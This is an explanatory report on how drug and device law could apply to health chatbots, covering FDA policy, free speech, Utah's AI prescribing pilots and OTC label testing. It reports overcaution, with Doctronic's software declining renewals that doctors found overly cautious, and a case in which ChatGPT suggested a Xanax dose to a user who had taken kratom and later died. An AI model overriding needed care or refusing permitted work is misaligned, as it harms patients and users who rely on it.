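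The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for healthy living. Some are not devices. Others may be, but the FDA does not intend to examine them or enforce the device rules against them, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Under the policy, a company can offer its product for goals such as weight control, sleep or relaxation, and can mention a chronic disease if doctors generally accept that healthy habits help with it. The careful wording of these claims closely resembles that of supplement labels. For example, a company may promote an app that tracks sleep and exercise as something that "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder takes the product outside the policy.

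A chatbot can easily break these limits in the middle of a conversation. Under the guidance, a product does not qualify if its interface or functions include references to specific diseases, prompts for specific clinical action, or guidance on treatment. It is unclear how broadly this list applies, because it appears in a passage about products that measure the body and, read literally, would conflict with the FDA's own anxiety example. The FDA also lets a wellness product suggest that seeing a professional may be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Under these terms, ChatGPT could have told Ayrin Santoso that her mother might benefit from a check-up, but it could not have given the useful part of its advice, a warning of a possible stroke.

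FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, concerns software that helps with medical decisions. To escape the device definition, such software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous glucose reading.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
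3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software for patients fails the third condition because patients are not health care professionals. The FDA says explicitly that software giving recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device.

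One of its examples is software that uses a patient's details to work out which class of OTC allergy drug should help most, then lists the available products. This software is not a device if it is for professionals and they can review its reasoning, but it would be a device if it gave the list to the patient. The FDA's reason is that a professional is better placed to notice a bad recommendation. The result is still odd, because patients can choose these drugs in a shop with no help except the label, yet software that could help them is regulated more strictly than the same software for professionals.

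The FDA chooses not to enforce this rule in some cases. The 2022 version of its separate policy on mobile medical apps extends this enforcement discretion to software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Ordinary symptom checkers do this, and many people ask chatbots for something similar. But the FDA wrote the policy with simpler software in mind, and a chatbot that also recommends a treatment goes beyond the functions it describes. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI leaves open which functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

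### A chatbot that is "not for diagnosis"

Suppose a company's terms say that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, but users type in their symptoms anyway and ask what they have. The chatbot replies with the most likely conditions. None of the exclusions applies, because the answer is about disease and goes to a patient. Whether the company is selling a device therefore depends on how it intends the chatbot to be used.

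The terms favour the company, but the shop in Duluth also had a disclaimer. The company's knowledge of what users do counts against it. So many people ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms that no large provider can plausibly be unaware of it. The device regulation expressly allows such knowledge as evidence, and the protection for unapproved uses doesn't apply because the chatbot was never legally marketed for any medical use. The design also counts against the company if the chatbot asks follow-up questions about the symptoms or reads the user's medical records.

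OpenAI's marketing could be the most damaging evidence against it. The company published the story of Santoso's mother in a report about ChatGPT's value in healthcare, and called one model its strongest for health. The FDA might reasonably read such statements as promoting a medical use. The agency has said a device's name can also be evidence of such a use, and gave the invented example "CardioCalm". The name "ChatGPT Health" is much vaguer, but it doesn't help OpenAI's case.

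The company has a serious argument that its chatbot is different. In the incense and Viagra cases, the stated purpose was a sham and almost every customer wanted the drug. In a case about surgical gloves, the only customer bought them solely for medical use. People really do use a general chatbot for letters, code, homework and much else. If a company's knowledge of some medical use were enough to make its product a medical device, search engines would be medical devices too, and so would the phone cameras people use to photograph their rashes.

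It is therefore hard to call a plain chatbot a device just because some people ask it about their symptoms. The case is much stronger if the company invites users to connect their medical records, interprets those records for them, and advertises the results. ChatGPT is hard to classify because, since July, it has been able to use connected records in any conversation. Even if a product meets the definition of a device, the FDA may not act.

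Relying on design as evidence could also discourage safety work. A company that tests its chatbot on thousands of medical questions and trains it to recognise emergencies makes it safer, but in doing so creates a record of medical purpose. The FDA has said in the Federal Register that it would not hold it against makers of approved drugs if they sent doctors extra warnings about an unapproved use. AI companies have no equivalent assurance for safety testing, so their lawyers have a reason to prefer that the companies know less about how their chatbots handle illness.

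### Known use against the cost of access

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that medical device law should apply to such chatbots. People will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI knows this and doesn't build in restrictions, they contend, the lack of restrictions is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent. They also point out that answers based on a user's own records look more authoritative than those on a general medical website.

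A disclaimer can't settle whether a chatbot is intended for medical use. But treating missing restrictions as proof of that intent goes too far, because almost every general tool lacks restrictions on some use that its maker can foresee. It would also let companies easily avoid the rules by making their chatbots refuse medical questions.

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* mainly argues that regulating mental health apps would make cheap, round-the-clock support harder to get. It puts the annual registration fee for a device company at $11,423, before the cost of paperwork and evidence. The article also reports that users of the chatbot Therabot saw depressive symptoms fall by 51%, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that these apps provide no treatment. That claim rests largely on how the companies describe their products, and the FDA does not have to accept those descriptions.

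The fee would be trivial for OpenAI or Google, though not for a small developer. For a general chatbot, the larger burden would be showing that it is safe and effective, and perhaps showing it again when the model changes. A slow review could then leave patients with an older, worse model while everyone else gets the new one. The FDA can approve some planned changes to a device in advance, which would help, but replacing the whole model is a very large change to plan for.

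Both articles treat device status as the main question, which leaves the FDA with two poor options. It can apply the full device rules to a product that answers questions on everything, or leave the product alone. The OTC drug system has options between these two, since regulators can allow open sale and still set conditions on ingredients, doses and labels. Device law also has categories with lighter rules, which the FDA could use for particular functions, but the agency hasn't yet explained how it would do so for consumer chatbots.

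### When advice is speech

Another objection to regulation is that a chatbot's advice is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law article, notes that the FDA arguably never had authority over some kinds of medical software, partly for this reason.

When drug and device companies objected to the intended-use rule on free speech grounds, the FDA replied that it was using their words as evidence, not punishing the words themselves. For example, a seller's claim that a powder cures cancer helps show that the powder is a drug. Courts have repeatedly accepted this argument, though it works less well for chatbots. OpenAI's advertising can still be evidence of what ChatGPT is for, but the product the FDA would be regulating also consists of words.

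American courts strongly protect published books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law and the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court left room to treat technical tools differently. It compared aeronautical charts to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. *Winter* was a claim for damages, so it doesn't decide what a regulator may require in advance, but it shows that courts will protect general information even when it is dangerously wrong.

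A chatbot's answer differs from the mushroom book because it responds to one person's circumstances. The Supreme Court considered a similar difference in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), about a man who published investment newsletters after losing his registration as an adviser. The majority held that the registration law did not cover newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. Justice White, writing separately, would have decided the case on free-speech grounds. He would have allowed regulation of someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client. A chatbot that reads someone's records and recommends a drug meets the first of those conditions. It is much less clear whether software exercises judgement on a client's behalf, and it has no professional relationship with the user.

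In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for a company that sold software telling customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company encouraged customers to follow the signals without thinking, and the court reasoned that the instructions worked more like commands to a machine than like an exchange of ideas. A chatbot that explains its reasons and invites questions has a better claim to First Amendment protection. The FDA also wants software for doctors to explain the basis for its recommendations, so explanations can make advice both safer and harder to regulate.

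Personal advice from a professional has less free-speech protection than a book, but courts have not settled how much less. The Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that professional speech is not a separate category with weaker protection, although states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Appeals courts have since disagreed about when advice counts as conduct. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its licensing law against Heather Del Castillo, a health coach who sold individual diet advice without a dietitian's licence. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Ronald Hines, a Texas vet who advised pet owners online without examining their animals. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court strengthened protection for professional speech by ruling for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as applied to her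 talk therapy.

The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a rule that forbids chatbots from discussing a treatment or requires official approval of what they say about it. It is weak against rules on a company's own advertising, because courts allow the government to punish misleading commercial claims. A rule requiring a company to measure how often its chatbot misses an emergency falls between the two. It would address how the product performs without dictating an opinion, but officials would still be judging what the chatbot said. The early free-speech ruling against Character Technologies is not enough to assume that regulators would win.

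### Where Britain and the European Union draw the line

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the product's purpose, but the law ties that purpose more closely to the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional material. The MHRA said in a 2023 blog post that a language model is likely to be a medical device if a company develops, adapts or promotes it for medical purposes, while a general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims. A developer's knowledge that people use its model for medical purposes therefore counts for less on its own than it might in the United States. A disclaimer doesn't protect a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, so promoting a chatbot with stories about it catching strokes would be risky in Britain too.

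EU device law likewise relies on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, and it excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for professional decision support, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that helps doctors prescribe can be a device. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such an assessment, though the resulting duties do not yet apply. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose is not high-risk by this route, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Its provider must still make clear that users are dealing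 with AI, unless that is obvious, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties, such as documenting how the model works.

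## Which uses need a professional

Once a product counts as a drug, regulators have to decide whether people can buy it without seeing a professional. For some years after 1938, American manufacturers largely decided this themselves. The law required adequate directions for use, but the FDA excused a drug from that requirement if its maker labelled it for sale only on prescription. One company might do this while a competitor sold the same drug over the counter, which left pharmacists unsure what they could sell to whom.

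The 1951 Durham-Humphrey Amendment, sponsored by two members of Congress who had worked as pharmacists, replaced the makers' choice with a legal test for which drugs need a prescription. A drug can need one because of its toxicity, other harmful effects, method of use, or the "collateral measures" that go with it. Lithium tablets are easy to take, for example, but the useful dose is close to a poisonous one, so patients need regular blood tests. The FDA can also require a prescription as a condition of approving a new drug, and most new drugs start that way.

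By default, all other drugs can be sold without a prescription. A manufacturer that labels a drug prescription-only when people can safely use it on their own has misbranded it.

The test applies to a drug at a particular dose and for a particular use. Americans have been able to buy 200 mg ibuprofen tablets without a prescription since 1984, but they still need one for 800 mg tablets. FDA regulations apply nearly the same test to medical devices. A video game that treats attention problems in children needs a prescription, while the FDA has cleared a version for adults to be sold without one. If part of a chatbot is a device, the FDA could therefore already ask whether people can use that part safely on their own.

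### How a drug moves to open sale

A prescription drug can move to OTC sale, a change known as a switch. The manufacturer usually applies for it and has to show, partly through tests on consumers, that people can use the drug without a doctor. Others can also request a switch. In 1998 a Californian health insurer petitioned the FDA to switch three allergy drugs, including Claritin, which would save the insurer the cost of covering them. The manufacturers objected, but the FDA's advisers sided with the insurer, and Claritin moved to OTC sale in 2002.

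Much of the safety evidence for over-the-counter (OTC) sale comes from years of prescription use. The FDA approved the contraceptive pill norgestrel in 1973 and allowed OTC sale 50 years later. An AI model usually goes out of use long before anyone could build up such a record.

Some drugs fail to move from prescription to over-the-counter (OTC) sale because buyers struggle to judge whether they should take them, even though the drugs aren't especially dangerous. The FDA's advisers rejected OTC sale of the cholesterol drug lovastatin three times between 2000 and 2007, largely because too many people in the trials misjudged whether it suited them. High cholesterol has no symptoms, so buyers needed a test result and some idea of their heart risk.

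### Conditions on the sale

Britain has a class of medicines that only pharmacies can sell. The United States has no general class like it, but regulators and Congress have put conditions on particular drugs.

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is safe for most people with a cold, but criminals can turn it into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's identity, record the sale and limit how much each person buys. Some states had acted earlier. The number of illegal laboratories and dump sites that police found fell by more than two thirds between 2004 and 2007, then roughly doubled by 2010. Producers had started sending groups of people to buy legal amounts from different shops, and had found a method that worked in small batches. Manufacturers also filled the open shelves with another decongestant, phenylephrine,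 so customers who avoided the counter often ended up with a drug that the FDA's advisers concluded in 2023 doesn't work when swallowed.

In September 1998, Britain limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Many people who overdose act on impulse and take whatever is in the house, so the government hoped smaller packs would reduce deaths.

A team led by the Oxford psychiatrist Keith Hawton estimated in 2013 that paracetamol poisoning deaths in England and Wales had been 43% lower than expected from the earlier trend, or 765 fewer over about eleven years. Other researchers doubted that the pack limits were responsible. A 2007 analysis found that deaths from several other drugs had fallen too, and researchers in Scotland found no lasting benefit there. Hawton's team adjusted for the fall in other poisonings and got much the same result,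 although it found no clear drop in liver transplants. The limits probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 is right only if the old trend would have continued for a decade, which nobody can check.

In December 2024 the FDA published a more general rule that lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if the buyer first meets an extra condition, such as passing an online questionnaire. The company has to show that a label alone would not be enough, and the FDA approves the condition together with the drug. The same drug can stay on prescription for people who prefer to see a doctor. A cholesterol drug is an obvious candidate, because the company could use the questionnaire to collect the buyer's test result and turn away anyone whose answers show a problem, though it would still rely on buyers to answer truthfully.

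### The FDA's grid for AI functions

The closest AI counterpart to these rules, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also sorts uses rather than whole products. The paper is not even draft guidance, and it doesn't change any policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes, and it applies only to functions that are already devices. *GenAI*, from the professional society RAPS, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance.

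*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging the risk of each software function on two axes. The first is how far the software directs or acts, which has four levels: information that doesn't direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Autonomy matters because an error is more likely to reach the patient when nobody checks it first.

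Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives the fullest account of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin both rank high, even though the software only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

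The table applies the two axes to four requests people might make of an AI system. The FDA's examples determine the chest pain and insulin entries, and the others follow from its descriptions.

| Function | How far the software directs or acts | How bad an error could be |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a term on a lab report | Informs only | Usually limited |
| Urging or discouraging emergency care | Directs | Severe if it wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, usually less so if it sends them in for nothing |
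| Setting a dose | Directs | Limited for a mild skin cream, severe for insulin |
| Renewing a prescription | Acts, with or without a doctor's approval | Depends on the drug and on what has changed since the last check |

Software that renews a prescription for a skin cream acts with more autonomy than software that discusses chest pain, but a mistake would usually do far less damage. The decision to require a professional should therefore not depend only on whether the software takes an action or gives advice.

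The FDA also considers the substance of an answer, not only its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. This is sensible because a user who reads an exact dose is likely to remember it.

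Advice about emergencies can miss a real one or send people to hospital unnecessarily. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would waste people's money and crowd emergency departments, and users would learn to ignore it. The FDA is considering both errors, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency may also treat functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for professionals, as it does in its guidance on decision-support software. That would move almost everything a consumer chatbot does into a higher-risk part of the grid.

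The grid measures the harm from a wrong answer but not the harm from getting no answer. Drug regulators do consider access. In 2023, they let shops start selling the overdose antidote naloxone because it saves lives only if someone has it to hand.

The larger gap is that the grid has no cut-off. Covington notes that it doesn't show how much scrutiny each region would get, or how the regions relate to the three existing classes of medical device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The 1951 test could help, especially the part about collateral measures. Officials could ask whether safe use depends on something the conversation can't supply, such as a throat swab or a physical examination. Deciding to start antibiotics for a sore throat often depends on one of these,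 while explaining a lab term doesn't.

### Therapy by prescription or over the counter

At a November 2025 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, the FDA raised the question of whether AI should require a prescription or be available over the counter. The panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression. In the first version, a professional had diagnosed the patient and prescribed the chatbot. The FDA then asked what would change if people could get it over the counter without a diagnosis, or if the chatbot made the diagnosis itself.

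Panel members saw more risk in the versions without a professional. Someone who feels low may have a different illness that needs different treatment, and a user may become suicidal when no clinician is following the case. These are good reasons to set stricter requirements for an OTC therapy chatbot, such as screening users at the start and reliably connecting them to a human in a crisis.

A prescription requirement would control less with chatbots than it does with drugs. A patient can't easily get lithium without a prescription, but someone who can't get a prescription for a therapy chatbot can discuss the same problems with a general one. If only the specialised product needs a prescription, the rule could push people towards a chatbot that nobody has tested as therapy, much as the pseudoephedrine rules pushed shoppers towards phenylephrine.

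### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah went beyond AI health advice in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions under a programme that allows officials to waive state rules for AI trials. The patient answers questions about the medicine and their medical history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

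The scheme covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the scheme to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs a licensed provider has already prescribed. The software can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The company also excluded injectable drugs.

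Oversight is meant to loosen in three phases. In the first, which covers the first 250 patients according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts of the second phase differ. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* describes a review soon after the software issues the prescription, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, which would leave most renewals without any review. In the third phase, doctors check only a random sample.

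Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of them approved 97% of the recommended renewals. So out of every 100 requests, the software recommended about two renewals that neither doctor accepted as they stood. It declined to renew 28, and doctors considered about nine of those refusals overly cautious.

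These results are encouraging but weak. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it, which favors the software. But a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. The state reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and has started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more cases, which would reduce needless referrals but might also let through more bad renewals.

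Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme on April 20, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of it only after it was running. According to KSL, the board argued that every refill requires a new check for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that the software screens for those things and that patients still have to see a doctor regularly. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board, expressing concern and calling for strong safeguards.

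The board is right that a renewal is a medical decision. Its argument would be stronger if it had compared the software with ordinary renewals, since a busy doctor may approve one after a glance at the chart. The pilot hasn't measured how often the software and doctors each miss a problem, which would be the useful comparison. The complaint about consultation is easier to accept, because the state could have involved the board before the launch with little effort. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

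The law is unsettled on whether a state can let AI prescribe. The 1951 amendment requires a practitioner "licensed by law" but leaves licensing to the states, which supports Utah's view that it may decide who prescribes. Bressman (2026) replies in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software also meets the FDA's definition of a device, and that a bill in Congress to let AI prescribe with state approval suggests that current law doesn't clearly allow it. A state can't waive federal rules, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

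Utah has moved on to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after they go out, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients. The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

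In both pilots, as under the FDA's 2024 rule, software questions the patient and then allows or refuses the drug. But the federal rule requires the company to prove that the questions work for each drug before selling it. Utah approved about 190 drugs in one agreement and is collecting the evidence as it goes. That is faster, and requiring a doctor's approval in the first phase makes it fairly safe. The state will face a harder decision when it removes that requirement.

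### Borrowing the pharmacist's duties

Another proposal is to hold chatbots to the duties that courts have imposed on pharmacists, whose role falls between a doctor's supervision and unsupervised purchase. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy had a customer's allergy to certain painkillers on file, and its computer flagged a prescription for one of them. The pharmacist overrode the alert, and the customer had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information has a narrow duty to warn the patient or call the doctor, because doing so imposes little burden.

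This duty suits a chatbot very well. If users have mentioned an allergy or connected their medical records, the software has the information and can easily add a warning. The duty doesn't require the company to investigate anyone.

In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's Supreme Court added a duty for pharmacists to notice patterns. The case concerned a customer who refilled prescriptions for an addictive painkiller much faster than the directions allowed. A chatbot could notice similar patterns within one conversation. For it to notice them over months, the company would have to keep a record of users' sensitive questions, which could deter the people who most need to ask.

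In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a pharmacy had given a customer a list of side effects that left out a serious one. The Massachusetts court held that by offering what looked like a full list, the pharmacy had taken on a duty to get it right. An incomplete warning can also be deadly in a chat. In May 2025 Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant drug with opioid-like effects, and asked whether Xanax would help his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but still suggested a dose. He died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his body, and his parents have sued OpenAI. A duty of completeness would cover such an answer, but it also gives companies a reason to say nothing or to hide the important warning among many minor ones.

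The analogy between pharmacists and chatbots is weakest on refusal. A pharmacist who won't fill a prescription keeps the drug from the customer, at least for the moment, but a chatbot that refuses to suggest a dose leaves the user with the drug. The pharmacist can also phone the prescribing doctor, while often no doctor is involved when someone asks a chatbot. Courts in many states still don't impose a general duty on pharmacists to warn. Where pharmacists do have legal duties, these mostly take effect through lawsuits after someone has been hurt. The duties would make a good list of what a chatbot ought to do with information it already has, but a company can't use them to determine beforehand which functions it may offer.

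### When one conversation crosses the line

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what "creatinine" means on his blood test. It explains that creatinine is a waste product the kidneys remove. He types in his result, which is high, and asks whether that is bad. Then he mentions a sore knee and asks how much ibuprofen to take. The usual dose is printed on every box, but ibuprofen can damage kidneys that are already weak. The conversation has moved from explaining a term to setting a dose, and the last question looks harmless unless the software takes his test result into account.

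According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper deals with this by assessing conversations as they would realistically develop. That helps when testing a product, but the company also needs a way to keep the product within the boundary while people use it.

A second AI model could check what each draft answer does before the user sees it. If the draft sets a dose, the chatbot would first have to ask about age, pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines. This would apply the 2024 rule to answers instead of sales. The checking model would sometimes be wrong, and users could give false information or claim to be asking for a friend.

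For riskier functions, the chatbot could collect the facts and pass them to fixed rules written by clinicians. Nolla's app works roughly like this. Innolitics gives another example, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol controls what happens. Bressman wrote four months later that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model, and the two accounts may differ only over what to call such a hybrid. Fixed rules are much easier to check than free text, but they cover only the situations they were written for, and people ask a general chatbot about all kinds of things.

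Passing difficult cases to a professional is the safest option for the individual, but also the hardest to provide. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so if 1% of them needed a professional, that would mean more than three million consultations a week. Telling them to see a doctor costs the company nothing, but it is close to a refusal for those who can't see one.

Users can also get round any of these checks by opening a new conversation or trying another company's chatbot. People could get round the paracetamol limits by going to another shop, but the limits still seem to have helped because some people didn't go. A pause may also help when a user in distress asks about an overdose. It will do much less to stop someone determined to find out a dose, who needs only one answer. The boundary is much easier to enforce for prescriptions, because a pharmacy can refuse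 any that come from software without permission to prescribe.

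## Labels, warnings and tests on real consumers

Manufacturers of OTC drugs have had to print directions and warnings since 1938, but for decades they could arrange them more or less as they liked. FDA's *Over-The-Counter Human Drugs; Labeling Requirements* (1999) then required every OTC drug to carry a standard panel headed "Drug Facts".

### The Drug Facts panel

The headings always come in the same order:

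| Heading | What the buyer does with it |
|---|---|
| Active ingredients and purposes | Finds out what the drug is, how much each dose contains and what each ingredient is for |
| Uses | Checks that the drug suits the complaint |
| Warnings | Rules the drug out, asks a professional first, or learns when to stop |
| Directions | Takes the right amount at the right intervals |
| Other information | Checks details such as sodium, which some people have to limit |
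| Inactive ingredients | Looks for anything else they want to avoid |
| Questions? | Phones the company, if it gives a number |

The warnings section is the most detailed. "Do not use" covers people who should not take the drug at all. "Ask a doctor before use if you have" covers existing illnesses, such as glaucoma, and symptoms that may need a diagnosis, such as a cough with a fever. "Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you are" mostly concerns other medicines. "Stop use and ask a doctor if" lists signs that something is going wrong or that the drug isn't working.

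Most people who commented on whether the label should mention pharmacists wanted it to, since pharmacists are easier to reach than doctors. Others feared that buyers would treat a pharmacist as a substitute doctor. The FDA decided that pharmacists can advise on interactions, for which they have training and databases, but that questions about symptoms should go to a doctor because they may require a diagnosis.

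The label follows the order in which a buyer has to decide what the product is, whether it suits the complaint, whether anything rules it out, and how to take it. Ingredients come first partly because companies sell different drugs under one familiar brand name, so a shopper who goes by the brand can pick up the wrong drug. A standard layout means people only have to learn where to look once, and it lets them compare two boxes line by line. The FDA drew on its experience with the Nutrition Facts panel on food, which consumers and nutritionists had praised. It also wanted plain words, and preferred "drug" to "medication" partly because "medication" has four syllables.

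The FDA tested the design on shoppers in eight malls. In one study, 1,202 people read a label in either the old format or the new one. Those given the new format got through it faster and found it easier, and the old format never did better. The FDA concluded that the new format would also help people make correct decisions about using a drug, which goes further than the results it described. Its one finding on correct decisions compares people who concentrated on the drug label with people who also had to remember a food label, rather than comparing the two formats.

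In the other study, 904 people ranked 16 versions of a label. Only the presence of a title made a significant difference to their preferences. Whether the warnings came before or after the directions made no significant difference, so the FDA chose the order based on how people shop. Neither study observed how people used the drugs at home.

### Whether people read and follow it

FDA's *21 CFR Part 330* requires directions and warnings to be in terms that ordinary people, including "individuals of low comprehension", are likely to read and understand when they buy and use the drug. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018), a research review, describes an analysis of 40 OTC products whose labels were too hard for an average consumer. The main text of the panel can also be as small as 6 points, about half the size of ordinary print.

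Many buyers don't read the whole label. In the surveys that Catlin and Brass collected, 42% of people said they read all of it when taking an OTC medicine for the first time, and 26% said they read the active ingredients. The true shares may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. In another survey, 80% said they were unlikely to keep the carton after starting the medicine. For many products, this means throwing away the warning about when to stop taking it.

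Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a good test of drug labels because it is safe at the recommended dose, but an overdose can cause liver failure. It is also an ingredient of many cold and flu remedies, so people who use two products can take too much without exceeding the dose on either box. To avoid that, they have to read the active ingredients on both boxes and notice that acetaminophen is in each. In one study, only about 24% of users knew both that their product contained acetaminophen and that they shouldn't combine it with another that did.

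Researchers asked 500 patients at clinics in Chicago and Atlanta to show how they would take over-the-counter acetaminophen products over 24 hours. With a single product, 24% would have exceeded 4 grams, the usual daily maximum. With two products, 46% would have overdosed by combining them.

People seem to do better in real use. Kaufman, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Five‐year trends in acetaminophen use exceeding the recommended daily maximum dose*, had 14,434 users keep an online diary for a week. They picked their medicines from a list, so they didn't need to know which ones contained acetaminophen. Over the week, 6.3% exceeded 4 grams on at least one day. The gap is unsurprising, since the clinic patients had to lay out a full day's doses, whereas someone with a headache often takes one or two and stops. Because the drug is so popular, 6.3% is still a lot of people, and the figure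 did not change between 2011 and 2016.

The FDA ordered stronger liver warnings in 2009, before the diaries began, so the flat trend can't show whether those warnings helped. It does suggest that the remaining overdosing would not disappear as people got used to the label.

### The three consumer tests

According to Bodie, when a company wants to sell a new drug over the counter, the FDA may require a label comprehension study, which tests whether people understand the label, and may recommend a self-selection study. An actual-use study follows people who take the drug. Each test covers more of what a customer has to do than the one before.

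In a label comprehension study, researchers give people the proposed label and ask questions about it, such as how many tablets to take or whether someone with liver disease should use the drug. Participants can look at the label while they answer, because the study doesn't test memory. Researchers often report results separately for people with limited literacy. For the heartburn drug omeprazole, 95% of participants understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row.

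**Self-selection studies** test whether people can use a label to judge if a drug is right for them. Participants read the label, consider their own age, illnesses and medicines, and say whether they could use the product. The researchers then compare each answer with the participant's medical details. Someone who understood every sentence can still answer wrongly, for example by forgetting that a blood thinner counts as "taking any other drug".

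In an actual-use study, researchers set up something like a shop, let people decide whether to buy the drug, and send the buyers home with it. They use diaries or later interviews to record how much the buyers take, for how long, and whether they stop when they should. In the omeprazole study, 19% of participants didn't meet all six conditions on the label, 21% didn't follow the course as directed, and 5% took more doses than recommended.

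These results got worse as the task became more realistic. Catlin and Brass think that even actual-use studies may overstate how well a label works, because people who fill in a diary every day know that someone is watching them.

Omeprazole went on sale over the counter in 2003 despite the errors. This was reasonable, because someone who takes it for ten days instead of fourteen may get less relief but is unlikely to come to harm. Catlin and Brass argue that the required score should depend on the consequences of misunderstanding a message, so a warning about a dangerous interaction needs a far higher score than an instruction about how long to take the drug.

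### Lovastatin

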